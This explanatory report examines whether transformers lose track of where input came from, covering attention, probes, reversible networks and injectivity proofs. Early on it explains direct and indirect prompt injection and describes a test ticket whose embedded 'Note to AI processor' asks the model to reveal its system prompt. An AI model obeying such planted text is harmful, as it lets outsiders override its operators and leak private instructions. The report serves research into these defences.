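# Does mixing inside transformers destroy information about where input came from?

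## What is mixing, and what would it mean to lose an input's origin?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a text, by repeatedly passing information between them. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) proposed the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. The network represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. At every layer, each vector takes in information from the vectors of other words. In this report, "mixing" means this transfer. After dozens of layers, each vector combines information from much of the preceding text, and it is not obvious that we can still tell from the vector where that information came from.

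The answer matters for security as well as theory. A model receives web pages and emails from strangers along with its operator's instructions, and an attacker gains if the model treats a stranger's text as an instruction.

### From text to hidden states

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list (about 37,000 entries in the English–German system of 2017). The model then looks up a vector for each token. These vectors had 512 numbers in the original design and can have tens of thousands in large models. A token gets the same vector wherever it appears, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would start from the same three vectors. To preserve the order, Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector that encodes each token's position. Many later models supply position during the attention step instead.

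From there on the model keeps one running vector per position. Each layer calculates something from the vectors and adds the result, rather than replacing what was there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one position after a given layer is that position's hidden state. A layer has two parts, attention and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Leaving out some rescaling, they update the hidden state $h_i$ at position $i$ in turn:

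$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \text{Attention}(h_1, \dots, h_i), \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + \text{MLP}(h_i)$$

The MLP transforms the information at each position separately, so only attention mixes information between positions.

Attention is a weighted sum. The model computes a "query" vector from the receiving position and a "key" vector from each position that might supply something, and the match between query and key gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to one. Each supplying position also has a "value" vector $v_j$, computed from its hidden state, and the output is

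$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

If the word "it" puts a weight of 0.7 on "trophy" and spreads the remaining 0.3 over other words, the output is mostly the value vector of "trophy", mixed with small amounts of the other words' value vectors. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged that averaging over positions reduces the "effective resolution" of the result. To counteract this, they ran several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Their model had eight heads in each attention layer, and each could weight the positions differently.

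Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity and so makes its weight zero. A hidden state therefore depends only on its own token and earlier ones, and only the last token's state can draw on the whole text. For example, a warning placed after a suspicious paragraph cannot change that paragraph's hidden states.

This arithmetic doesn't settle whether information about an input's origin survives. Elhage and colleagues point out that what a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless another layer deletes it, and that different heads can write to separate directions of the vector without interfering with one another. But space in the stream is limited. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some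 neurons and heads free up space by adding the negative of what an earlier layer wrote.

### One sequence, several sources

A chat window shows separate turns, but the model receives one continuous sequence. OpenAI's harmony package, for instance, turns a system message, a developer's instruction ("Talk like a pirate!") and a user's greeting into a single list of tokens. The provider's software separates the parts with role tags, special tokens that mark text as system, user, assistant, reasoning or tool output. *A Theory of Prompt Injection* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that when a user types the characters of a tag, the model normally receives ordinary tokens instead of the special token.

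The tags are meant to indicate how much authority each piece of text has. System text outranks user text, and the model should treat tool output, such as a web page it has fetched, as information rather than instructions. A text's source role is its status as either instructions to follow or data to process. The network has no separate channels for instructions and data. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, note that sources with different levels of trust enter one token sequence and pass through the same layers.

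Prompt injection attacks exploit this arrangement by getting a model to follow text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The attacker can type the instruction into the chat (direct injection) or hide it in a document, email or web page that someone else asks the model to process (indirect injection). In one of Gupta and Tembey's test cases, the model is asked to summarise a support ticket containing a phone number, a date and a "Note to AI processor" that tells it to treat the ticket as configuration and reveal its system prompt. The name echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes a visitor's input as a command. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending data and command separately. Current language models enforce no such boundary inside a prompt, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025).

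"Where a piece of input came from" can mean several things:

- Token identity: which token stood at a given place.
- Position: where in the sequence it stood.
- Tagged source: which role tag the text falls under.
- True author: who actually wrote the text.

Anyone who recovers the whole token sequence also recovers each token's identity, position and tagged source, but not necessarily its author. A 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, reproduced in DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, used the user role both for what end users type and as a "catch-all" for any other data the model should receive. An email that a user pastes into the chat is tagged as user text even though a third party wrote it. Ye and colleagues give a starker case, in which an operator rewrites one of the model's earlier replies and the model continues from the rewritten version as if it were its own. If two different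 histories lead to the same tokens, every hidden state is also the same, so no method of inspection can tell the histories apart. That information was missing before the first layer ran, so mixing cannot have destroyed it.

### A toy model of blending

Suppose a language has three tokens, with values 1, 2 and 5, and a hidden state is a single number equal to the current token's value plus 0.3 times the previous token's value. There are nine possible pairs of current and previous tokens.

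| | Previous 1 | Previous 2 | Previous 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current 1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Current 2 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Current 5 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

All nine sums differ, so anyone who knows the rule can look up 2.5 and conclude that the previous token was 5 and the current one 1. Blending the two values therefore loses no information. A map like this, which never sends two different inputs to the same output, is called injective.

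If the weight is 1 instead of 0.3, "1 then 2" and "2 then 1" both give 3. This is a collision, meaning that two different inputs produce the same state. We can still tell from the state which two tokens occurred, but not their order, so it has kept token identity and lost position. Rounding can also cause collisions. With a weight of 0.3 and every sum rounded to a whole number, "2 then 1" (1.6) and "1 then 2" (2.3) both become 2.

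Whether blending destroys information therefore depends on the weights and the precision of the numbers, not just on the fact that inputs are added. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room to keep sums apart. A later section covers a theorem that exact collisions almost never occur in idealised arithmetic, but real computers round their numbers.

### Total information and usable information

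Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For an input $X$ and a state $S$ it is

$$I(X;S) = H(X) - H(X \mid S)$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the input beforehand, in bits, and $H(X \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. If all nine toy pairs are equally likely, $H(X)$ is 3.17 bits. With the weight at 0.3 the state reveals all 3.17. With the weight at 1 it reveals 2.50, because three of the six possible sums leave two orders open.

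The data processing inequality is the rule that processing a signal cannot increase its mutual information with the source. Each layer of a transformer computes its states from those of the layer below, so later layers cannot add information about the input. The rule applies to a layer's hidden states taken together, but a single position's state can gain information about earlier tokens as depth increases, because attention brings that information in from their positions.

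An injective step loses no information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove this in two lines in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Processing can never increase mutual information, and undoing an injective step is itself a kind of processing. Since undoing the step restores the original in full, the step can't have lost any information. They conclude that if every input gives a distinct set of vectors, the vectors of the language model BERT contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw sentence does, so searching them for grammar tells a researcher nothing new about the amount. Mutual information would also have the same value at every layer, which makes it useless for comparing layers. The argument sets aside the limited precision of real numbers in a computer.

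Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that does vary. Their starting point is an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory the ciphertext reveals as much as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, yet nobody without that computation learns anything from it. They therefore fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer may use, for example all linear classifiers, and define the usable information that a state $S$ gives about a property $Y$ as

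$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(S \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid S)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid S)$ is the lowest average prediction error (measured as log loss) that any predictor in the family can reach when given the state, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest that any can reach without it. When the family contains every possible predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

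Processing can increase usable information. In the toy language, suppose the observer may use only one cutoff and wants to know whether the current token is 1 or 2. The states for 1 are 1.3, 1.6 and 2.5, and those for 2 are 2.3, 2.6 and 3.5. The two ranges overlap, so the best cutoff gets five of the six right. If a layer then turns the three states for 1 into the number 1 and the three states for 2 into the number 2, a cutoff gets all six right, but the layer erases the previous token. Usable information about the current token rises even though total information falls, so a probe that improves with depth is no evidence that the network has kept everything.

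### What a probe can show

The standard tool for studying an input's origin is a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict some property of the input. It is easy to read too much into a probe's scores.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and a small neural network 97.3%. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probes to predict those labels. The linear probe scored 71.2% and the neural network 92.8%. Since the random labels have nothing to do with grammar, the neural network must have identified each word and memorised its label, and it could have done the same with parts of speech. The gap in accuracy between the real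 and random tasks, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. They observe that if a state loses nothing, a strong enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that a researcher who wants to measure how much information a state contains should use the strongest probe available, even one that can memorise. They are right about that question. But a strong probe shows little about how accessible the information is. They concede that accessibility is a separate matter and still needs a rigorous definition. Much of the dispute goes away once researchers say which of the two they want to measure.

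Probes also need a separate control for position. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the researchers trained probes to predict which states from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to a right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well using position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes still beat the shuffled version. For probes of tagged source, the obvious shortcut is style. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that in ordinary chats, text under the user tag also tends to read like a question or a request. A probe trained on such chats may therefore never learn the tag.

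Probes also need testing on unfamiliar data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a probe for malicious requests that scored 100% on data like its training set and 16.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests. A low score is also ambiguous, because the property may be present in a form that this kind of probe cannot extract. For example, the single cutoff in the toy language failed on states that a look-up table decodes perfectly.

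### Recoverable, readable, used

Claims that a transformer "keeps" or "loses" the origin of its input can appeal to any of three standards:

- Information is recoverable if some procedure, however costly, can compute it from the hidden state.
- It is readable if a simple probe, usually a linear one, can extract it.
- It is used if changing it inside the model changes what the model does.

Readable information is always recoverable, but the toy language shows that recoverable information isn't always readable. Testing whether a model uses the information requires a different kind of experiment. Suppose the toy model answers "yes" whenever its state is above 4. The state is above 4 when the current token is 5 and below 4 otherwise, so the previous token never affects the answer, even though it can be recovered exactly from the state. Only an intervention would show this. If we replaced the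 state with one from a run that differs only in the previous token, the answer would stay the same.

Experiments on trained models give mixed results on this point. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a model's states along the direction found by a probe for singular and plural, and the model got better at matching verbs to subjects. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the states, and found that removing an easily probed property did not necessarily hurt performance much. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues asked models that take both images and text whether a picture contained a certain object. Linear probes on the hidden states could recover the colours of the other objects with near-perfect accuracy, although the question did not require them. A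 probe's failure also does not prove that the model does not use a property, because the model's MLPs are not linear and can respond to patterns that a linear probe misses.

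## Must a deep network discard information to work?

In *i-RevNet*, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built a network that contradicts the idea that deep networks succeed by discarding information. Many researchers believed this for much of the 2010s. An image classifier should answer "cat" wherever the cat sits and however bright the room is, so it seemed that its layers must gradually delete position and lighting. If that were true of networks in general, losing an input's origin would be a normal side effect of good performance. The paper called the belief widespread and cited the main evidence for it, that researchers had trouble reconstructing images from the hidden states of common networks.

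### The information bottleneck

The belief had a mathematical version. Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999 that a good representation $T$ of an input $X$ keeps what helps to predict the label $Y$ and as little else as possible. It minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much a bit about the label is worth compared with a bit about the input. This trade-off is the information bottleneck.

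Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, looked for information loss in a small network with 12 binary inputs, giving 4,096 possible input patterns. The layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. To estimate mutual information, the researchers sorted each neuron's output, which ranged from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins. Early in training, the layers gained information about the label. In a second, much longer phase, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression largely explained why deep networks do well on new data instead of memorising their training examples.

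The estimates depended heavily on the size of the bins. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues pointed out that the network adds no noise and that its activation function, tanh, never gives two different numbers the same output. For almost any weights, the 4,096 patterns therefore produce 4,096 distinct states at every layer, and the true mutual information stays at 12 bits throughout training. When they made the bins smaller, the estimates approached 12 bits.

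Binning a neuron's outputs can make information look lost when it is not. Suppose a neuron computes $\tanh(wx)$ and receives the inputs 3 and 4. With $w = 0.3$ the outputs are 0.716 and 0.834, which fall in different bins. If training raises $w$ to 1, the outputs become 0.9951 and 0.9993, which both fall in the top bin. The estimate counts this as lost information, although the exact outputs still distinguish the inputs. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier experiments had measured clustering, in which the states of inputs with the same label move closer together during training.

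Saxe, Bansal and colleagues found that the compression phase disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged (*On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, 2018). They also found networks that generalised without compressing, and others that did the reverse. According to the review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), Goldfeld's group built examples that generalised better when training prevented tight clusters.

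None of this proves that ordinary networks keep all the information in their input. ReLU, for example, turns every negative number into zero. Saxe and colleagues also found that when part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the measured information about that part fell, even while information about the whole input rose. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) reports that later work has also produced inconsistent results. A more direct way to test whether a network must discard information is to build one that cannot and see whether it still works.

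### Layers that run backwards

*The Reversible Residual Network* (Gomez, Ren and colleagues, 2017) describes a network made mostly of reversible layers, designed to save memory during training. Training normally requires storing every layer's states. With a reversible layer, the computer can instead discard the states and recalculate them from the layer's output when needed.

Their network, RevNet, splits each state into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and updates them in turn:

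$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1)$$

$F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. To go backwards, we start with $y_1$ and $y_2$. Since $y_1$ is known, we can compute $G(y_1)$ and subtract it from $y_2$, which gives $x_2$. With $x_2$ we can compute $F(x_2)$ and subtract that from $y_1$:

$$x_2 = y_2 - G(y_1), \qquad x_1 = y_1 - F(x_2)$$

For example, let $F(u) = u^2$ and let $G(u)$ be $u - 4$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. If $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, then $y_1 = 3 + F(2) = 7$ and $y_2 = 2 + G(7) = 5$. We recover the inputs by computing $x_2 = 5 - G(7) = 2$ and then $x_1 = 7 - F(2) = 3$. Neither function has an inverse, because $F$ gives 4 for both 2 and −2, and $G$ gives 0 for every number up to 4. The method still works because it only computes $F$ and $G$ again and subtracts the results, so it never has to invert them.

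On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, RevNet's first guess was wrong for 23.10% of images, compared with 23.01% for an ordinary residual network of similar size. But RevNet kept a few layers that shrink the image by skipping positions, which discards information.

i-RevNet removes this exception. Where an ordinary network shrinks the image, i-RevNet rearranges it, for instance by turning each two-by-two block of values into four values at one location. It loses information only at the very end, where it averages over the image and computes a score for each category. Jacobsen and colleagues compared two versions with standard networks on ImageNet:

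| Network | Invertible up to the final step | Error on first guess | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | No | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | No | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, similar size | Yes | 26.7% | 29 million |
| i-RevNet, larger | Yes | 24.7% | 181 million |

A network can classify well without discarding information, but the invertible network needed about seven times as many parameters to match the ordinary ResNet. At a similar size, it was two percentage points less accurate. Jacobsen and colleagues thought more engineering could narrow the gap, since they had tried few settings.

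They also found that, with depth, images of the same category moved closer together and became easier to separate from other categories, even though every image remained recoverable. Usable information about the category therefore rose while total information stayed constant.

### Inverting an ordinary residual layer

A network can also guarantee an inverse without splitting the state in two. An ordinary residual layer computes $y = x + g(x)$, which can lose information if $g$ cancels $x$. For example, if $g(x) = -x$, every input gives zero. *Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) rules this out by limiting the Lipschitz constant of $g$, the largest factor by which $g$ can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 0.9 and two inputs are a distance $d$ apart, adding $g$ can bring them at most $0.9d$ closer, so their outputs stay at least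 $0.1d$ apart. Any constant below 1 likewise prevents different inputs from giving the same output.

There is no formula for the inverse, but repeated guessing finds it. Start with $x^0 = y$ and compute

$$x^{k+1} = y - g(x^k)$$

Suppose $g(x) = x/2$ and the true input is 4, so $y = 6$. The guesses are 6, 3, 4.5, 3.75, 4.125 and so on. The error halves each time because the Lipschitz constant of $g$ is one half.

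The restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, a network with the limit at 0.9 had an error rate of 6.78%, compared with 6.69% for the same design without a limit. A stricter limit of 0.5 raised the error rate to 8.71%. Reconstructions looked perfect after 5 to 20 rounds of guessing. Without the limit, 100 rounds failed to recover the CIFAR-10 images but did recover handwritten digits from a network trained on digits. The failure on CIFAR-10 doesn't prove that the network gave any two images the same output, because a layer can have an inverse that this procedure cannot find.

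### Reversible language models

The same ideas carry over to transformers. *Reformer* (2020) used reversible layers to save memory and performed on par with ordinary transformers. Gal, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning*, describe several reversible designs, one of which keeps two vectors, $q$ and $p$, at each position. Leaving out rescaling, a layer computes

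$$q' = q + \text{Attention}(p), \qquad p' = p + \text{MLP}(q')$$

This is RevNet's rule with attention as $F$ and the MLP as $G$. Attention can give the same weighted average for different inputs, but the layer loses nothing, because $p$ remains available to calculate the average again and subtract it. This guarantee covers the vectors at all positions together, because undoing the attention step at one position requires $p$ at the earlier positions too. Reversibility alone therefore does not mean that a single hidden state contains the whole text.

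Another of their designs updates the state at layer $\ell$ from the two layers before it:

$$p^{(\ell+1)} = p^{(\ell-1)} + 2h\, f(p^{(\ell)})$$

Here $f$ is a normal transformer block and $h$ is a fixed step size. Given the outputs of two neighbouring layers, we can recover the output of the layer before them by subtraction. Gal and colleagues report that their models match or outperform ordinary ones, at least at the sizes they could train with modest resources. They also convert existing models to a reversible form by fine-tuning them. *RevFFN* (2025) similarly wraps reversible blocks around the layers of an existing Qwen model.

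*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes the largest example, a model with about 120 billion parameters trained on a single machine with eight GPUs. The model's layers use substitutes for standard attention that require less computation. An ordinary version would not fit in the machine's memory, so Shravan had nothing to compare the final loss with, and the report gives no benchmark scores. The project shows that people can train a reversible language model at this scale, but not how reversibility affects quality.

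Most language models have no built-in inverse of this kind, but they may still keep different prompts distinct. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) builds on a proof that they almost always do so in exact arithmetic.

### Inverses that fail on a computer

An inverse that exists on paper can fail once a computer rounds the numbers. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, compared RevNet's additive rule with a popular variant that also multiplies:

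$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = s(x_1)\, x_2 + t(x_1)$$

As long as $s$ is never zero, we can invert each layer by subtracting $t$ and dividing by $s$. In the toy example, $s$ is 0.1 and $t$ is 0.123456789. Suppose $x_2$ starts at 1 in one run and 2 in another. Each layer shrinks the difference tenfold, so after ten layers both values are close to 0.137 and differ by one ten-billionth. A standard 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, too few to distinguish them. The two runs therefore end in the same state, and no inverse can separate them.

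Less extreme shrinking also causes trouble, because going backwards magnifies whatever rounding error is present. If $\delta$ is the error from the forward pass and $\delta_2$ the error from the backward pass, then

$$\text{reconstruction error} \le \text{Lip}(F^{-1})\,\lVert\delta\rVert + \lVert\delta_2\rVert$$

where $F$ now stands for the whole network and $\text{Lip}(F^{-1})$ is the Lipschitz constant of its inverse. A difference that halves at every layer on the way forward doubles at every layer on the way back. Over 30 layers that is a factor of about a billion.

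Behrmann and colleagues found such failures in trained networks. They tested Glow, an invertible image model trained on CIFAR-10. The reconstruction error was infinite for every image of random noise and for 37% of images in a collection of textures, but for none of the CIFAR-10 images. A model can therefore pass a test of invertibility on data like its training data and still fail on other data.

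Good accuracy did not rule out this problem either. A CIFAR-10 classifier with the multiplying rule classified 89% of images correctly, but its reconstruction error was infinite. The additive version had similar accuracy and an error of only 0.043. A training penalty that kept both directions stable reduced the multiplying version's error to about 0.001 without hurting accuracy, so careful design can prevent the problem. Gomez and colleagues also noticed rounding errors in RevNet, but the errors did not significantly affect its final performance. A later section covers how much rounding matters in ordinary language models.

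### Keeping the input without using it

A perfect inverse shows that a network keeps all the information in its input, but not whether its answer depends on all of that information. To find out, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an invertible ImageNet classifier in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image has pixel values. The first 1,000 are scores for the 1,000 categories, and the classifier picks the category with the highest score. The remaining numbers don't affect the decision, but rebuilding the image requires them.

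Jacobsen and colleagues combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran an invertible network backwards. The resulting picture looks like the second image, but the classifier gives it exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. They could pair almost any visible content with any set of scores. The classifier's error was 29.5%, similar to the 30.4% of a small standard ResNet. They produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary, non-invertible ResNet by searching for suitable images.

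The unused numbers don't affect the answer, by design, but they contain much of what a person would use to name the object. When the researchers trained a second classifier on only those numbers, it did even better than the original. They blame the standard training objective for leaving this information unused. It rewards the network for putting enough information into the scores to get the training labels right. Once a few features are enough for that, the objective doesn't reward using the rest.

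They demonstrated this with handwritten digits by adding a single pixel whose location revealed the correct digit. The invertible network made no errors in training. When they removed the pixel from the test images, it misclassified 57% of them, although the digits were plainly visible and the network still kept every detail of them. An ordinary ResNet misclassified 74%. A language model could likewise keep a role tag in its hidden states but rely on an easier cue, such as whether the text sounds like a request.

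Jacobsen and colleagues changed the training objective by adding a penalty whenever a second classifier could predict the label from the unused numbers. This pushed information about the label into the scores, and errors on the test without the pixel fell from 57% to 35%.

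## Can two different prompts produce the same internal state?

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary language models almost always keep different prompts distinct in exact arithmetic. The proof covers decoder-only transformers, the causally masked kind that generates text.

The theorem concerns the last token's hidden state, the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. Let $\theta$ be the list of all the model's parameters (its weights) and $r(s;\theta)$ the last token's state after the final layer when the model reads prompt $s$. If the starting parameters are random and training takes any finite number of gradient descent steps, then with probability one

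$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

for every pair of prompts up to the model's maximum length. A single vector therefore identifies the whole prompt. Parameter settings that cause collisions do exist, but the chance of landing on one is zero, like the chance that a dart hits one exact point on a board.

### Why random parameters avoid collisions

In the toy language, whose tokens are worth 1, 2 and 5, let $w$ be the weight on the previous token. "1 then 2" gives $2 + w$ and "2 then 1" gives $1 + 2w$, which are equal only when $w = 1$. Across all pairs of prompts, only 15 weights give two different prompts the same state: 0, ±1/4, ±1/3, ±3/4, ±1, ±4/3, ±3 and ±4. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one of these.

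A transformer has billions of parameters, so nobody can list its bad settings. Nikolaou and colleagues instead use a general fact about real-analytic functions, which are functions that match a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, like a curve on a page. ReLU is not analytic, because it is zero for all negative inputs but not for positive ones.

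The parts of a standard transformer are analytic in the parameters. The vector look-ups and matrix multiplications are polynomials. Softmax uses exponentials and divides by a positive sum. LayerNorm, the rescaling step that earlier formulas left out, divides by the square root of a positive number. Adding, multiplying or chaining analytic functions gives another analytic function, so for any two fixed prompts the squared distance between their states,

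$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2,$$

is analytic too. It is zero exactly where the prompts collide. Either the two prompts collide at every parameter setting, or they collide only on a set of measure zero. To rule out the first possibility, it is enough to find one setting that separates them, even if that setting would make a useless language model.

If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, it is easy to find weights that give them different last states. With all the attention and MLP weights set to zero, the last state is the last token's vector plus its position's vector, and we can choose these vectors so that the two prompts have different sums.

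If the prompts have the same length and the same last token, the difference between them must reach the last position through attention. Nikolaou and colleagues activate a single head whose queries and keys make the last position attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ. The head's value vector there is non-zero for one prompt's token and zero for the other's. In an 11-token prompt, for example, a score of 6.9 at that position and zero elsewhere gives that position 99% of the attention weight, and the remaining 1% is too little to cancel the difference.

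Any two different prompts therefore produce the same internal state only for a set of parameter values with measure zero. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, there are finitely many pairs of prompts. The union of finitely many measure-zero sets also has measure zero, so randomly initialized parameters fall outside all of them with probability 1.

### Why training does not create collisions

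Training changes the parameters, and it might conceivably push them towards a collision. One step of gradient descent is

$$\theta \mapsto \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the step size. The proof doesn't track where training ends up. It shows that a step cannot squash a spread-out range of possible parameters into a set with no volume.

For a single parameter with loss $\theta^2/2$, each gradient descent step multiplies the parameter by $1 - \eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If $\eta$ is 0.1, one step takes starting values between 0 and 1 to values between 0 and 0.9, a shorter range that still has positive length. If $\eta$ is exactly 1, every starting value lands on 0.

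With many parameters, the determinant of $I - \eta \nabla^2 L(\theta)$ gives the factor by which a gradient step scales small volumes. It is also analytic, so if it is nonzero at one setting of the parameters, it is nonzero everywhere except on a set of measure zero. When every parameter is zero, the determinant equals $(1 - \eta^2 \lVert w \rVert^2)^d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the state vector and $w$ is the difference between a uniform guess over the vocabulary and the correct answer. Since $\lVert w \rVert$ is always below 1, the determinant there is positive for any step size between 0 and 1. A step can therefore stretch and bend a region of parameters but cannot flatten it to zero volume. This holds for any finite number of steps and any choice of training batches.

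### How many-to-one parts make a one-to-one whole

The theorem seems to conflict with the fact that individual parts of a transformer can turn different inputs into the same output. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's average, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) give the same output. Attention can produce the same weighted average from different inputs, and a layer's output can cancel the vector it is added to.

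These facts apply to all possible vectors, whereas the theorem is about a finite set of prompts. With arbitrary numbers, the toy rule "current plus 0.3 times previous" can give the same result for different inputs. For example, a current value of 1.3 and a previous value of 0 give 1.3, as do 1 and 1. But 1.3 and 0 are not tokens, and no two pairs of actual tokens give the same sum. LayerNorm also collapses lines of vectors to single points, but it would make two prompts collide only if their vectors were on the same line, and for almost all parameters no two are.

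### Other layers and the output

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) had already proved a weaker result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They showed that an untrained transformer with random weights almost surely gives different prompts different states at every layer, if the states at all positions are compared together. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this guarantees only that if two prompts differ at some position, the states at that position differ. It doesn't establish whether the state at the last position still reflects an earlier difference, which is the harder question about mixing.

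von Strauss extended the last-token theorem to each layer. Either some pair of prompts collides at that layer for every parameter setting, or collisions have measure zero. In the second case, a small enough change to a collision-free model leaves it collision-free, and an arbitrarily small change can remove the collisions from a model that has them. If every layer falls into the second case, random initialisation and smooth training avoid collisions at all layers at once.

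The result also extends to the model's output. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) sketches a proof that different prompts almost surely give different probabilities for the next token. The only new step is to find a setting of the model's weights for which the two outputs differ, which can be done by choosing output weights that make a different token most likely for each prompt. So even if two prompts both make "dog" the most likely next token, their full lists of probabilities will almost surely differ.

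Hu and colleagues use this to study hidden influences in training data. Suppose a model with the system prompt "You love cats" writes thousands of number sequences. In theory, no other system prompt fits the expected output as well, so the numbers identify the prompt even though no reader could spot it in them. In practice, their search method produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, but the wording was only similar to the original.

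### What the proof assumes

The assumption that activation functions are analytic is realistic. Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 well-known models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and all use analytic functions in their MLPs.

Exact arithmetic is unrealistic because computers store numbers with finite precision. Suppose a vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so that each token takes 16 bits to specify, and a computer also uses 16 bits to store each number in the internal state. Once prompts have more tokens than the state has numbers, there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must produce the same state. The theorem cannot be used to determine which prompts these are or whether anyone would ever write them.

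The assumptions about training are also idealised. The proof requires every parameter to start from a continuous random distribution, but programmers usually start some at fixed values, such as 1 for LayerNorm's scale. Von Strauss allows for Adam and other smooth training methods, but his guarantee does not cover clipping, hard limits on the weights or low-precision updates, all of which are common. When training breaks these assumptions, the guarantee no longer applies, but this does not show that collisions occur.

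People can also build exceptions by hand. If two tokens have exactly the same vector, swapping one for the other leaves every hidden state unchanged. This could happen with role tags if a developer added two new tags with the same starting vector and never trained them. Nikolaou and colleagues also describe a model with two identical position vectors and weights that suppress every other sign of position.

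Their formal proof assumes that each position has its own learned vector, but many newer models supply position only through the attention scores. In such a model, the prompts "a" and "a a" produce the same internal state at their last token. Both tokens of "a a" start from the same vector, so they have the same value vector $v$. Attention weights add up to one, so the output is $v$ whatever the scores are, just as it is for "a" alone. The same happens at every layer, whatever the model's parameters. Many models put a special token at the start of each prompt, which allows the two states to differ, but the example shows that the theorem needs checking for each design.

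### Searching for collisions in trained models

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and Python code, and compared the last-token states of all pairs, about 5 billion in total. They counted two states as colliding if every number matched to within a tiny tolerance, roughly one part in 100,000. They found no collisions at any layer of any model. The smallest distances between two states were:

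| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

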